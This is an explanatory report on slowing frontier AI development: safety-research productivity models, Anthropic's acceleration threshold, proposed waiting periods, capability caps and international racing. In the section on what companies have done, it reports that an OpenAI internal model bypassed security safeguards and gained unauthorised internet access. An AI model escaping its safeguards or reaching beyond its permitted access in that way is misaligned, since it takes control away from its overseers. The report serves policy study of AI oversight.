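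In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so safety knowledge must halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the full reduction would take 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12). If safety research is less productive than Gan's fitted value, the reduction takes proportionally longer.

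| Productivity of safety research, compared with the fitted value | Months needed with all computing power in safety |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 8.6 |
| The same | 17.2 |
| 0.57 times | 30 |
| A quarter | 69 |

Below 0.57 times the fitted value, no rule lets the government keep both promises. Gan's proposal, "learn-then-replay", needs about 0.69 times that value. Under it, the company first puts everything into safety, then repeats the development path it would have followed at full speed. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late can do the same capabilities research with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

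At that minimum productivity, learn-then-replay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the five-year value of AI services, including all of the value in the first two years, when every spare chip goes to safety. A company with shareholders would be unlikely to volunteer for that. If safety research is as productive as the fitted value, the version with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of learning, and they lose 4.1% of the five-year value.

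These results depend on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in units of danger avoided. If AI help doubled that productivity, the 17.2 months would fall to 8.6, and a regulator could easily meet a strict limit on danger with a short delay. But a regulator who counts on such a gain and doesn't get it will have to either exceed the limit or extend the delay.

### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

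Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is a doubling in the pace of capabilities progress, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra explains that the company's July 2026 safety policy measures this doubling against the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research, and that expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

In the filing for its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that the company has already crossed it, and METR thought it plausible that even the mid-July models had crossed it.

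Brinsa adds that Anthropic was less certain in its private August report than in its public claim that the figure was below two. The company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The dispute shows that a sharp threshold means little when the measurement is vague. METR's interval for the speed-up extends well above and below two, so a company that judges itself can defend either answer. The answer also depends on the choice of baseline, because progress across the industry had already sped up in 2024.

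### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and on the 29th of that month six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it includes no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, it doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much from going faster. The audits could still reduce risk if they made companies work harder on safety.

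In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. He still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

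The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company couldn't use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The company could presumably still use the model for safety research, which would make the rule a form of differential progress. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

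### What a 90-day wait buys

At a labour uplift of 3, a safety researcher does in 90 days what would take 270 days without AI. At an uplift of 10, the researcher does 900 days' work, or about two and a half years. In the same 90 days, a team of 100 would do roughly 74 researcher-years of work at an uplift of 3 and 247 at an uplift of 10.

Results grow more slowly than labour, so the table also applies the earlier formula for progress speed-up to the same 90 days.

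| What safety researchers get in 90 days | Uplift of 3 | Uplift of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Work per researcher | 270 days | 900 days |
| Progress if labour's share is 0.8 | 217 days | 568 days |
| Progress if labour's share is 0.5 | 156 days | 285 days |

If AI makes each researcher three or ten times as productive, Anthropic's 14 days allow 42 or 140 days' work per researcher. Work that runs on calendar time doesn't speed up, so a 90-day period still allows only 90 days of it.

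These figures also assume that the wait delays dangerous AI by exactly as long as it lasts. It probably doesn't, because capabilities researchers keep working with the previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff. They found that a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to each new AI model, but it is limited because the AI model that researchers fall back on is only slightly behind.

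Lifland got similar results. If the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that dominates top experts by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These results only weakly confirm Gould and Bostock's, because both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model and Lifland calls the figures highly uncertain.

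In his September essay, Amodei wrote of gaining an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't achieve this. In the earlier worked example, doubling the speed of all research left safety a year late. A four-month delay would make up about a third of that year. How much safety research the delay would add depends on how capable AI is at the time, as Carlsmith argues, and on whether the company gives its safety researchers enough chips to use that AI.

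Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Lifland finds even 14 days "non-negligible" and useful as practice, but wants a longer wait.

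### What companies have done so far

Anthropic also put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

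Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous AI by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continued in the meantime. But Anthropic did move people from building the next model to protecting it, which is the kind of shift the third camp wants. Better security also makes later slowdowns safer, as Christiano argues.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that slowing down hurts them commercially. These episodes show that a leading company can stop for weeks, but not that it could stop for a year. Anthropic chose a 14-day delay for itself while recommending 60 to 90 days for everyone. The Straits Times links this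 gap to pressure from investors, whose shares in Anthropic had fallen below their offer price the week before.

### A limit on capability itself

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman suggested a different kind of limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The companies would have to put adequate safeguards in place before each increase. In Carlsmith's terms, they would not advance the capability frontier until the safety range had moved.

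A rule that limits AI capability needs a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, measured after pre-training. Companies would adopt the same limits on this and other measures, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on the company's behalf, published its own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers the measure an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he thinks a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

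The last objection is the most serious. Because reinforcement learning comes after pre-training, a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model. It would also rely more on the kind of training that worried Leike in early 2025. Other measures could make up for this, and Pachocki proposed some, but the companies would have to agree on them.

### Rivals who carry on

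A company that slows down alone may lose its lead. In Gan's racing model, when one company slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety the rule would provide. Gan also finds that if every company published its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to that pace even without the rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish.

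Foreign rivals also limit what a national law can achieve. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival. A 90-day wait that sets developers back by up to five months could use up most or all of that lead. Lifland thinks safety needs many years, which is longer than any country's lead. He wants an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

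Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that others copy its safety practices, because leading also gives them a reason to race. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He also says that a company that is behind can still influence others, though less strongly, which weakens his case for staying in front.

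### Who gains from the rules

Critics also suspect that companies ask for rules that protect their position. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Some of the proposals would favour the largest companies. If a rule let every company use up to 5% of its computing power for capabilities research, the company with the most chips could do the most research, and a newcomer couldn't catch up by devoting a larger share to it.

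A waiting period's bias is less obvious, because it applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. It mostly holds back the leaders, while companies behind them can keep copying. Other parts of Amodei's plan also don't fit the accusation well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he says that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company trying to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite. Even so, a sincere proposal can entrench the company that makes it, so legislators should judge the rules by their effects.

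### Gaming the measures

Any limit on capabilities research gives companies a reason to call that research something else. A team that trains a model to find software flaws, for example, could describe the work as a product, as security or as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would let a cap slow AI progress even if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid it. They also want reasonable experts to agree on which activities the definition covers.

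They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up capabilities research, and they mostly ignore activities that need little computing power. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they reject it because they think companies should be able to use their remaining computing power to improve safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and knowledge.

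Limiting risk itself avoids the problem of definition, but Gan's ceiling works only if assessors can estimate the danger directly. The errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe in safety assessments would affect those estimates too. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which inspectors can at least measure.

Safety research could lose out under such a cap. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their categories prove too hard to apply, regulators could simplify them by dropping the exemption for narrow safety work. Safety teams would then compete with capabilities teams for limited computing power, at companies that make their money from capabilities.
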